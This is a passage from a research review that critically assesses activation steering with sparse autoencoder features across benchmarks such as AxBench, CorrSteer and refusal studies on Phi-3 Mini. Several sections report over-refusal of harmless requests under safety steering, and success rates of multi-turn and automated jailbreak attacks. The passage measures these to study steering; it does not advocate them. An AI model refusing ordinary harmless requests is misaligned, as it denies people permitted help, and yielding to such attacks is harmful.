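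Easier concepts aren't the whole explanation, though. On the concept rating alone, SAE features with the Neuronpedia labels trailed prompting by a wide margin, and the new labels closed most of that gap. The features that the paper's method selected also steered better than random ones when both groups used the old Neuronpedia labels, even when the selection didn't use the output score. Removing the output score from the full method lowered the results only modestly, and less sparse SAEs did about as well as sparse ones.

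This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detect a concept didn't help. But AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list, including concepts that no feature represents well, while the rebuttal kept only the best matches from thousands of features. A feature that detects a simple topic almost perfectly may also steer well, even if a feature that is only slightly better than others at detecting a vague topic doesn't.

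The same method failed on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the Llama Scope SAEs. It is unclear whether the model, the SAEs or the range of steering strengths caused the failure.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Even if labels and detection are uneven guides for single features, an SAE with more interpretable features overall might still steer better. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity.

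A language model writes a description of each feature from examples, then uses it to predict which new texts activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct. Steering is measured with the AxBench procedure on 100 features per SAE.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. They found $\tau$ = 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54, with about 50 active features per token) and absent among the least sparse (−0.05, with about 820).

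Wang and colleagues then selected features by a new criterion, the change in token confidence. They compute $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token, with and without the feature amplified. If amplifying the feature raises $p_{\max}$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.11, a change of −1.5. They look for features with a large change in either direction. Unlike the output score, this criterion doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely.

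| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The 52.5 percent improvement over the output score that the paper reports is the difference, in percentage points, between two average gains. Compared with no selection, selecting features by the new criterion raised the score by about 128 percent, and selecting them by the output score raised it by about 75 percent. Relative to selection by the output score, the new scores are 41, 37 and 13 percent higher. Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

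After selection, $\tau$ fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the features that steer best, but the data don't quite support this. The interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, while the steering score now describes only a small group of its features, so we should expect a weaker correlation. Scores from fewer features are also noisier, which pulls the correlation toward zero, and the intervals before and after selection overlap. To test the conclusion directly, researchers would have to compare interpretability and steering feature by feature within the selected groups.

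The modest correlation before selection is better supported. It is a slight reason to choose a more interpretable SAE for steering, but a direct steering test would be far more informative.

### Adding a feature's neighbours

The AxBench studies steer with one feature at a time, although a dictionary may spread one concept over several features, as with the tree in the section on redirecting a robot. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to combine those features. They start from existing methods that compare a model's activations on positive and negative examples, rank features by how much they differ between the two sets, and combine the top $k$ into one vector.

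For each top-ranked feature, they also include the features further down the ranking whose decoder directions are most similar to it, until they have $k$ features. They then multiply each added feature's weight by its cosine similarity to the top-ranked feature, so one with a similarity of 0.6 enters at 60 percent of its usual weight.

They tested this on three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. With two models and four ranking methods, that made 24 comparisons. The neighbours raised the average success rate in all 24, but usually only slightly. The median gain was 1.2 percentage points, with a range from 0.02 points to 4.5 points (from 80.8 to 85.3 percent on toxicity in Llama-2-7B).

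Other evidence that the usual ranking misses good features is weaker. Liu and colleagues built 32 sets of features, each combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets beat the top 100, but a few would do so by chance even if all the features in that range were equally useful.

Plain difference-in-means steering beat SAE features in AxBench. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best SAE method with neighbours did much better than plain difference-in-means steering on sentiment and toxicity in both models, for example 66.9 against 45.0 percent on sentiment in Llama-2-7B. The two were level on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B (60.1 and 60.3 percent). The SAE methods had the same labelled examples and combined many features, so they in effect removed the less relevant parts of a difference in means. This differs from picking one SAE feature by its label.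 Liu and colleagues didn't run their method on AxBench, so its score there is unknown.

### What moved the scores

The studies that used AxBench changed several things at once:

| Study | Labels | Features in the final score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic | All on the list | For each text |
| Arad and colleagues | Automatic | Those with a high output score | After averaging |
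| *Steering LLMs?* | Tags from forum users | The 50 best matches with a tag | For each text |
| Wang and colleagues | Automatic | The best-steering group with a large change in confidence | As in AxBench |

The scoring explains part of the gain in the rerun by Arad and colleagues, but not the gains elsewhere. Without selection, Wang and colleagues got 0.13 to 0.17 with their own SAEs, close to the original 0.165. Results for the random Neuronpedia features in *Steering LLMs?* were also largely consistent with AxBench. The low scores for unselected features are therefore reproducible under the original scoring, and the higher starting score of Arad and colleagues is the outlier.

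Selecting features had the most consistent effect. It raised the score in every study that tried it, whether features were selected by output score, confidence or match with a tag. Better labels probably come second. They helped both prompting and SAE features, but seem to have helped SAE features more, judging by the concept ratings. The amount of data used to choose the steering strength may have contributed to the rebuttal's results, though no study isolated its effect.

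All three kinds of selection also changed which concepts were in the test. A score of 0.5 on the concepts that SAE features handle best and 0.165 on a fixed list can both be correct. The 0.5 is relevant to someone who can pick any feature that works, while the 0.165 is relevant to someone who needs to steer toward a given concept.

Two conclusions hold wherever researchers tested them: prompting introduces a concept into a text better than SAE features do, by a wide margin on Gemma-2-9B, and a feature chosen by its automatic label usually steers poorly. SAEs do not always steer worse than difference-in-means directions; the exceptions are selected features and combinations of many features. It remains unknown whether SAE features can match LoRA, because nobody has scored both on the same selected concepts with the same method.

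### What the judge can't see

A judge reads only the text, so its mistakes directly affect the score. *Steering LLMs?* gives examples in which the judge rated the concept 0 although the text clearly reflected it. A model steered toward "spain" wrote a code comment in Spanish, and one steered toward "cavalry" mentioned a horse in a sentence about a chicken. The overall score is a harmonic mean of the judge's ratings, so a single wrong 0 reduces a text's overall score to 0.

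The paper also had Danish undergraduates rate some texts. They gave higher scores than the judge on some scales, but the trial was small and showed no clear bias toward any method. A bias toward prompting is still plausible, because a prompt contains the concept's label and the resulting text will often repeat the label's words. Steering with a feature doesn't use the label, so the text may express the concept through related words, which this judge seems to miss. AxBench also used GPT-4o-mini for nearly everything, including the steering prompts, the training texts for the other methods and the ratings, so a quirk of that model could favour those methods.

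AxBench includes a sample output that was supposed to explain natural selection while expressing the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The text is about sunshine, laughter and picnics and never mentions natural selection. Its printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, the reverse of what a reader would expect. The sample before it has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge.

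A high score can also be less impressive than it sounds. When the model in the rebuttal was asked to say "good evening" in French while being steered toward "alcohol", it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. AxBench rewards inserting a concept where it doesn't belong, and we can learn little from it about steering for a purpose, such as making a model more honest.

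Even if every rating is right, AxBench provides incomplete evidence about cause. Some of its concepts, such as "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something", would appear in many texts without any steering. Unlike the score of Tan and colleagues, the AxBench score doesn't subtract an unsteered or random-direction control, so it doesn't measure a feature's specific effect. This doesn't affect the ranking of methods much, since all of them are tested on the same concepts. The instruction and fluency ratings partly test selectivity, but only on the steered answer, not on the model's other abilities.

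*Steering LLMs?* argues that successful steering confirms a feature's true label, because steering is a causal experiment. Successful steering does show that pushing along the decoder direction makes the model write about the concept. But the text about drinking responsibly would fit the label "health advice about alcohol" just as well, and a judge asked only about "alcohol" can't distinguish the two labels. Nor does the result show that the model uses the feature without steering. To test that, researchers would have to remove the feature from texts where it is naturally active and see whether the model stops writing about alcohol.

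The AxBench ranking is also weak evidence against using SAEs to understand a model. Prompting wins because the model was trained to follow instructions, and a prompt may well work by activating the same features that an experimenter could steer directly. The judge would see the same kind of text in both cases.

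## Features chosen by their link to a benchmark score

On AxBench, a judge decides whether a text contains a concept. Benchmarks with an answer key don't need a judge, and they make it possible to choose features that are active when the model answers correctly. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) use this method to steer Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks.

### Correlate first, steer later

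The model first answers up to 4,000 training questions without steering. For each answer, the method records whether it was right and how active every SAE feature was on the generated tokens (usually the highest value, if there were several tokens). With $z_i$ for a feature's activation and $y$ for correctness (1 or 0), it then computes the correlation

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

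and picks the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. The steering strength is the feature's average activation over the right answers. Suppose a feature has the values 5, 4, 1 and 0 on four answers, of which only the first two are right. The correlation is 0.97 and the strength is 4.5.

When the model answers new questions, the method adds 4.5 times the feature's decoder direction at every step, starting with the last token of the prompt. Results determine both the features and the strengths before the run, and nothing that happens during an answer can change the vectors, so this is fixed steering. In slides from 2026, Cho and colleagues call it static steering and name *Control Reinforcement Learning* as the planned dynamic version. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applies 16 of the published Llama features, at their published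 strengths, to test questions in different combinations.

The method has three versions. CorrSteer-A uses one feature per layer, and CorrSteer-S uses only the best feature overall. CorrSteer-P starts from the features of CorrSteer-A and keeps those that, when used alone, raise the score on validation questions. Only CorrSteer-P tests each feature, although Cho and colleagues describe their approach as correlation followed by a causal test. Both of the paper's headline gains come from CorrSteer-A.

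### The gains and the data behind them

The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B in percent, with standard deviations over five runs (three for GSM8K).

| Benchmark | Unsteered | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 54.70 ± 1.22 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 30.40 | 30.93 ± 0.19 | 30.63 ± 0.13 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.46 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 66.00 ± 2.15 |
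| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 75.38 | 76.53 ± 0.23 | 76.48 ± 0.64 |
| HarmBench, requests refused | 46.61 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 66.08 ± 20.20 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.78 | 3.74 ± 0.07 | 3.80 ± 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | 53.10 ± 0.74 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of "+3.3%" on MMLU and "+27.1%" on HarmBench. These are percentage-point gains, and the relative gains are about 6% and 58%, respectively.

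The researchers chose features using training questions and measured scores on test questions, so they didn't just pick whatever scored best on the test. MMLU and BBQ have fixed test sets, but HarmBench doesn't, so each run splits its 400 requests anew into 108 for choosing features, 12 for validation and 280 for testing. With only 12 validation requests, one answer changes the validation score by about 8 points, which may be why CorrSteer-P's results on HarmBench vary so much.

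Cho and colleagues justify using a feature's highest activation instead of its average with scores on the same benchmarks they use for evaluation. This choice is therefore less cleanly separated from the results than their other design choices. On HarmBench, the model refused 67.5 percent of prompts with the highest activation and none with the average.

### How a score can rise without the ability

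A correlation with right answers doesn't reveal why the other answers were wrong. In the example with four answers, the two wrong ones might have been asterisks instead of letters. The feature would then detect answers in a valid format, and steering with it could raise the score without any gain in knowledge. Similar problems can arise from a preference for certain options, from length and from a general tendency to refuse. Each has its own test:

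| Possible explanation | Test | Run for *CorrSteer*? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Restrict both models to valid letters and compare them | For MMLU-Pro; for MMLU, only the unsteered model was restricted |
| Preference for certain options | Count how often the model picks each option, and shuffle their order | Not for letters; a partial check on BBQ |
| Length | Compare the lengths of answers, and rescore them with the same cut-off | No, but it can't matter where the answer is one token |
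| Refusal rate | Apply the same features at the same strength to harmless requests | Yes, in one run |

On MMLU, the unsteered Gemma scored 55.39 percent when restricted to the letters A to D, similar to the result in *Control Reinforcement Learning*. Cho and colleagues conclude that CorrSteer-A does more than improve the answer format, because it reached 56.32 percent in the same run. But CorrSteer-A averaged 55.48 percent over five runs, only 0.09 points above the restricted model. Fine-tuning reached 55.75 percent, so it may also have mainly taught the model to answer with a letter.

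The results on MMLU-Pro are clearer because both models had the restriction. CorrSteer-A raised the score from 14.00 to 17.56 percent without the restriction but only from 30.30 to 31.00 percent with it, so about four fifths of the gain disappeared. The restriction alone more than doubled the unsteered score.

Cho and colleagues disagree that format explains the gains. They removed all features whose labels refer to structure, such as punctuation or code, and steered with the remaining 14, whose labels refer to subjects such as medicine or mathematics. The model then scored 55.12 percent on MMLU, which preserves 89 percent of the gain, and they attribute that share to knowledge. But Arad and colleagues found that a feature's label may not match its effect, so a feature labelled "medicine" could still make the model answer with a letter. The steered score is also slightly below what the unsteered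 model scores when it has to choose a letter.

The best candidate for a real improvement is Llama on MMLU-Pro, where CorrSteer-A turned 100 wrong answers into right ones and 45 right answers into wrong ones. That difference is too large to be chance, although better answer formatting or a preference for certain answer letters could still contribute. On MMLU, Llama gained only 0.3 points.

Steering can raise a multiple-choice score by making the model favour one option. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is always that the text doesn't contain the information, so a model that picks this option more often will score higher even if it hasn't become better at recognising ambiguity. On the unambiguous questions, the same habit lowers the score. When Cho and colleagues applied the features chosen on ambiguous questions to the unambiguous ones, the score rose slightly, from 75.42 to 76.10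 percent. This is decent evidence that CorrSteer-A's gain isn't merely due to such a habit. They report no such test for CorrSteer-P, which had the larger gain. For MMLU, they don't report how often the model chose each letter.

On HarmBench, the same small classifier identifies refusals both when choosing features and when computing the final score. As in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, steering may therefore favour text that only sounds like a refusal. In some published examples, the steered Llama says it doesn't know or isn't an expert, which counts as a refusal.

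Even with a perfect classifier, a model can score 100 percent by refusing everything. Cho and colleagues therefore varied the strength in one run with Gemma and also measured refusals of harmless requests from XSTest, a test set with harmless requests that sound dangerous:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.37% | 52.21% |
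| Half | 54.64% | 9.47% | 52.31% |
| Default | 60.36% | 21.89% | 52.00% |
| One and a half times | 60.36% | 36.69% | 51.37% |
| Double | 7.50% | 6.51% | 49.89% |

At the default strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 points and refusals of harmless ones by almost 20. This looks more like a general increase in refusals than the targeted improvement that Cho and colleagues take the table to confirm. At double strength the model produces broken text, which the classifier doesn't count as refusals.

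They also cite XSTest's overall accuracy, which barely changed (86.35 percent before steering and 86.98 after). But steering changed only about 33 outcomes there on average, counting both directions, while the default strength in the table above caused 33 additional wrong refusals on its own. The two results probably come from different sets of features, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence about the features chosen on HarmBench.

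### Random features that ruin the model

As a control, the researchers picked the same number of features per layer at random, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.29 percent. Guessing among four letters would give 25 percent, so the model had mostly stopped answering with a letter, although the researchers call the result comparable to chance. When its output was restricted to letters, the model scored 28.66 percent, still far below the unsteered model's 55.39 percent.

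This shows that the choice of features matters, since steering with the selected features doesn't ruin the model. But a control that ruins the model can't show whether the 3-point gain is specific to those features. Testing this would require random pushes of equal size, as in the robot experiments, at a strength that leaves the model working.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the labels for right and wrong answers before choosing features. Only one layer then had a feature with any positive correlation, yet accuracy fell to 6.24 percent, or 28.63 percent with restricted output. Oddly, this one feature lowered accuracy as much as a set of random features did, to within a tenth of a point. The two controls may share a fault unrelated to the features.

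A side experiment is more informative about the gain. Steering with one feature plus the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ raised MMLU accuracy to 55.38 percent, whereas CorrSteer-S, with one feature and no bias, averaged 52.99. The bias is a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, so it doesn't represent any particular concept. Cho and colleagues attribute its effect to better formatting.

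### A side-effect measure that rewards format repair

Cho and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the number of answers that went from right to wrong by the number that changed in either direction. On MMLU, CorrSteer-A turned 182 right answers wrong and 697 wrong answers right, for a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning turned 1,108 right answers wrong and 1,616 wrong answers right, for a ratio of 0.41.

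CorrSteer-A therefore does less damage for about the same gain. But the ratio covers only the benchmark used to choose the features, so a model could lose its ability to write French without changing the ratio. The ratio also favours methods that fix the answer format. If steering turns 100 asterisks into letters and 40 happen to be right, the ratio is zero, because the asterisks were already wrong and no answer gets worse. For Llama on MMLU, where there was little to gain, 299 answers became right and 264 became wrong, giving a ratio of 0.47, and chance could easily produce such a split.

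### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

In an early study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) directly tested the side effects of steering on other abilities. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They looked for features that were active during a single refusal and found fewer than 100 candidates among their SAE's 24,576 features. They then clamped candidates to a high value and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts.

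| | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
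| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering clearly made the model more resistant to unsafe prompts, including attacks that weren't used to choose the feature, but it didn't make the model better at telling unsafe WildGuard prompts from safe ones. The gap between refusals of unsafe and safe prompts was 52 points without steering, 50 at the lower steering value and 28 at the higher one. A system prompt telling the model to consider safety protected it better against multi-turn attacks than steering did, with almost no loss of ability, but led to even more refusals on XSTest.

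The loss of ability is harder to explain than the unnecessary refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, so a preference for that letter may explain part of the loss there. Such a preference can't explain the drop on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

Amplifying a feature for philosophy also reduced the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did. The drop therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature this strongly rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and refusals of safe ones from 3.1 to 11.9 percent, a better tradeoff than in Phi-3 Mini. But MMLU scores still fell by 9 points and GSM8K scores by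 18.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

O'Brien and colleagues also found a setting that reduced the model's performance less. They clamped two features at once, to values between 4 and 6 instead of 10 or 12, and tested the model against an automated type of attack. At a value of 4, the success rate of attacks tailored to Phi-3 Mini fell from 53.8 to 13.0 percent. MMLU fell by 3 points, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K rose slightly. Much of the original loss in performance was evidently due to the clamping strength, at least for this type of attack. The results table has no figures for harmless requests, so the weaker setting may still cause unnecessary refusals.

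They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. That would protect the model's ability to answer ordinary questions, but the result would depend on the classifier as well as the feature.

CorrSteer spreads smaller pushes over many layers and largely avoided the loss of ability, dropping only 0.2 points on MMLU, but it increased unnecessary refusals. The master's thesis on feedback steering reports a better balance on the same model. The three studies used different attacks and models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the methods.

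*REINS* (2026) compares several methods on the same refusal test, including CorrSteer and a version of the method of O'Brien and colleagues. Its random control sets the same number of randomly chosen features to zero. As with the random features in the robot experiments, many of these may already be inactive, which would make the control too easy to beat.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers Qwen3 models to refuse every request, not only harmful ones. It counts any answer containing a set phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a model that apologised and then complied would also pass. The experiment tests whether features can produce refusals, but a high score is not evidence that the steering makes a model safer to use.

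### Answering in another language

Output language is a convenient target for steering because software can identify it reliably and changing it should in principle leave the content intact. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 sentences in parallel translation to look for features more active in one language than in five others. They also used the difference in activation as the steering strength.

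They first asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and steered them toward German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. The output was in the intended language about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent when the prompt named the language. But the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 12 with steering and 32 with prompting.

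Zwirner and colleagues attribute the low scores to length. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly but then kept writing, sometimes repeating the same digits. If 60 words of nonsense follow a perfect 20-word translation, only a quarter of the words can match the reference. The extra text is a real side effect, since users would see it too, but it isn't a loss of translation ability. Cutting off each output after the translation and rescoring it would show how much of the drop comes from the extra text. The published German example also has ungrammatical word order and the Chinese one leaves out the verb "crashed", which suggests that the models may have lost some translation ability too.

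The reported scores are also somewhat too high because the researchers chose features using the same results they reported. They tested the top three features in each layer, 96 in all for Llama, on 100 sentences per language and reported the best feature's score. If 20 of these features had a true success rate of 80 percent, the best of them would score around 87 percent by chance.

A second task gave Llama-3.1-8B a text and a question in English and required an answer in another language. GPT-4 judged 100 answers per language and method.

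| Language and method | In the right language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German, prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German, both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish, steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish, prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish, both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese, steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
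| Chinese, prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese, both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steering did better than prompting here for Spanish and Chinese, and combining the two methods did best. Prompting may have done poorly because this version of Llama isn't trained to follow instructions.

Zwirner and colleagues conclude from the last column that steering keeps the quality of the answers about the same. The evidence for this is weak. Only 20 of the prompted answers were in Chinese, and 13 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 82 percent. The column also compares different questions, since each method got a different subset of its answers into the right language. The middle column doesn't help either, because it is almost exactly the product of the other two, so a correct answer in English must have counted as wrong. To find out how steering affects the quality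 of the answers, the researchers would have to count correct answers in any language, with and without steering.

### Auto Steer and the loss of coherence

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, chooses features automatically. A user types a goal such as "be funny", and the tool generates texts that do and don't fit the goal, finds features that distinguish them, and sets a strength for each feature. The strengths stay the same while the model writes.

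Small-scale tests in January 2025 compared Auto Steer with adding the goal to the prompt. They covered ten goals with 30 prompts each, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fitted the goal. Auto Steer reduced coherence by about 0.6 points, while prompting left it intact, and Auto Steer's answers generally fitted the goal no better. When steered to be more creative, one model filled its story about a forest with the words "ideas" and "creative".

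Combining the prompt with Auto Steer changed the behaviour most, as it did for the output language, but the text still lost coherence. On the larger model, steering worked better on both measures when another language model picked three features and their strengths from a list of ten. The tests didn't vary the steering strengths Auto Steer used, so it is unclear whether weaker steering would have kept the text coherent and still changed its style.

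## A language model that recovers while it is being steered

When steering fails, it is usually either too weak to matter or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a rarer outcome, in which the model recovers while it is still being steered. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward a feature for human body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering continued at the same strength. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

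This is fixed steering with rollout evaluation. No external controller adjusts the steering, so the only feedback comes through the text, where off-topic words can affect what the model writes next.

### Features, strengths and second attempts

The researchers used 38 practical questions, such as how to change a bike tire or solve quadratic equations. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each question, they excluded the 100 SAE features most active in the model's normal answer, so that the steering would be irrelevant to the question. Where features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because drift toward an abstract concept is harder to detect. They drew features at random from the rest and added the decoder direction at every generated token.

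They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. Unsteered answers average about 90. Most scores are either high or very low, so an average of 30 may mean that a third of the answers score 90 and the others zero.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counts a new attempt only if the model explicitly starts over, for example with "Let me try again". The judge scores each attempt on how well it answers the question and avoids the steered topic. A response counts as a recovery if a later attempt improves on the first.

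Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8 percent. The other four models made a second attempt in at most 1.2 percent and recovered in less than 1 percent. The models also differ in architecture and training, so these results don't show that size caused the difference.

A recovery can still be a poor answer, because a rise from 10 to 15 counts as much as one from 0 to 75. A first attempt that breaks off early may score low partly because it is incomplete. Only about half of the restarts led to an improvement.

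### Other explanations for the restarts

McKenzie and colleagues found that the models made no second attempts in 7,892 unsteered responses, so ordinary self-correction on these questions can't explain the result.

The SAE features aren't essential either. For Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33 because the results there were better and easier to interpret. To test whether the restarts came from applying directions at the wrong layer, they built 62 other directions from the model's activations on Wikipedia article titles. With these, the model recovered in 3.6 percent of 278 responses (95 percent interval 2.0 to 6.5), close to the rate with SAE features. The recovery is therefore evidence about pushing a model off topic, but little evidence about SAE features in particular.

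The restarts could also depend on a strength just below the point where the text becomes incoherent. To test this, the researchers tried ten strengths, applying each one to all features. Recoveries peaked at 1.0 percent of responses, slightly below the usual strength. With about 226 responses per strength, that is only two recoveries, so the position of the peak is very uncertain. The researchers also report that 83 percent of restarts led to an improvement at a somewhat lower strength. This would require at least five improved responses, or 2.2 percent, which doesn't fit a peak of 1.0 percent unless they smoothed the values.

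There is better evidence that steering in general works only within a limited range of strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1.4 million steered texts from three small models. As the strength rose, the share of texts that expressed the concept and still answered the prompt first rose and then fell, and the best strength varied widely between concepts. Recoveries, then, plausibly also need steering that is strong enough to disrupt the answer but weak enough to leave the model able to write a better one. This also makes models harder to compare, because at the same average score of 30, one model may write coherent text about the wrong topic while another writes gibberish and has less chance to recover.

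The researchers also had four other language models regrade 1,000 responses. The judges agreed at least 90 percent of the time on whether a response contained several attempts, and all of them ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the definition of a second attempt still excludes responses that return to the question without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also looked for these silent recoveries. It gave high scores to texts that had never left the topic, and where it rated the recovery at 8 or more out of 10, a human gave 3.3 on average, so they didn't use it for their results. The smaller models may recover more often than they explicitly restart, but nobody has a reliable count of the silent recoveries.

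These checks don't rule out the repetition penalty as a cause. This setting makes words the model has already used less likely, and the researchers used it to reduce endless repetition under strong steering. It could also make it harder for the model to stay on the steered topic, and so encourage a restart. The unsteered runs don't test this, because they contain no repetitive text for the model to escape, but repeating the steered runs without the penalty would.

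### The off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart

A restart might mean that the model has some internal signal that its activations are being disturbed, or it might be a reaction to the strange text the model has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B as the beginning of its own answer.

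| Condition | Restarts | Share of restarts that improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, steering off | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

The text alone can trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful restart less likely. This is also evidence against restarts being a symptom of a damaged network, since nothing disturbs the activations in the first condition. The comparison between the rows is approximate because the researchers no longer had the counts for the steered runs at each length.

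They then asked why the model stays on topic after a restart. Once it has written a few sentences about probability, that context also makes it more likely to continue on the topic. In 447 recovered responses, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 8.7 for steered text without a prepared opening. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of matched length from an unsteered answer, the steered continuation scored 30.4. Ordinary on-topic context therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points gained.

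McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering. But part of it probably comes from selection, because they included only responses that had already improved and didn't filter the comparison texts in this way. A fairer test would keep only the sentence that announces the restart, generate several new steered continuations from it, and score all of them.

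### Removing 26 features

To find features that contribute to recovery, the researchers generated one unsteered answer to each of the 38 questions and shuffled the answers, so a question about omelettes might precede instructions for folding a sheet. A search tool then returned 26 features whose activation differed between the matched and shuffled pairs.

Only some of these fit the name "off-topic detectors", which an earlier version of the paper gave them. Eight were more active on average when the answer matched the question, and several others showed almost no difference. Their labels include "Document structure and formatting tokens" and "Hesitation and uncertainty markers".

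| Features removed during steering | More than one attempt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features (three sets) | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active, which makes them a better control than the unmatched random features in the robot experiments. Removing the selected features left the score of the first attempt almost unchanged (27.4 against 26.3), so the removal didn't simply weaken the steering. Recoveries fell by 1.0 point, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 if we treat the responses as independent. This is decent evidence that these features have a specific effect, but nearly three quarters of the recoveries remain without them.

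The researchers had chosen the features using the same questions they tested them on, so they repeated the test on 20 new questions. Removing the whole set reduced recoveries from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a difference of about three responses out of 240. Removing only the features that were more active off topic gave 3.3 percent, and removing only the others gave 2.9 percent. The samples are too small to rank these results. But if the set simply detected off-topic text, removing the second group shouldn't have reduced recoveries.

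The 26 features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of recovered responses as in responses that were on topic from the start. This doesn't show that the features predict a restart, because any off-topic text might activate them. The missing comparison is with steered responses that went off topic and never recovered.

### More restarts, but not better ones

Adding an instruction to the question had a much larger effect than removing features. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, second attempts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. The share of second attempts that led to an improvement stayed at about half. The instruction describes almost exactly the behaviour that the judge counts, so some of the increase may come from corrections that the model would otherwise have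 made without stating them.

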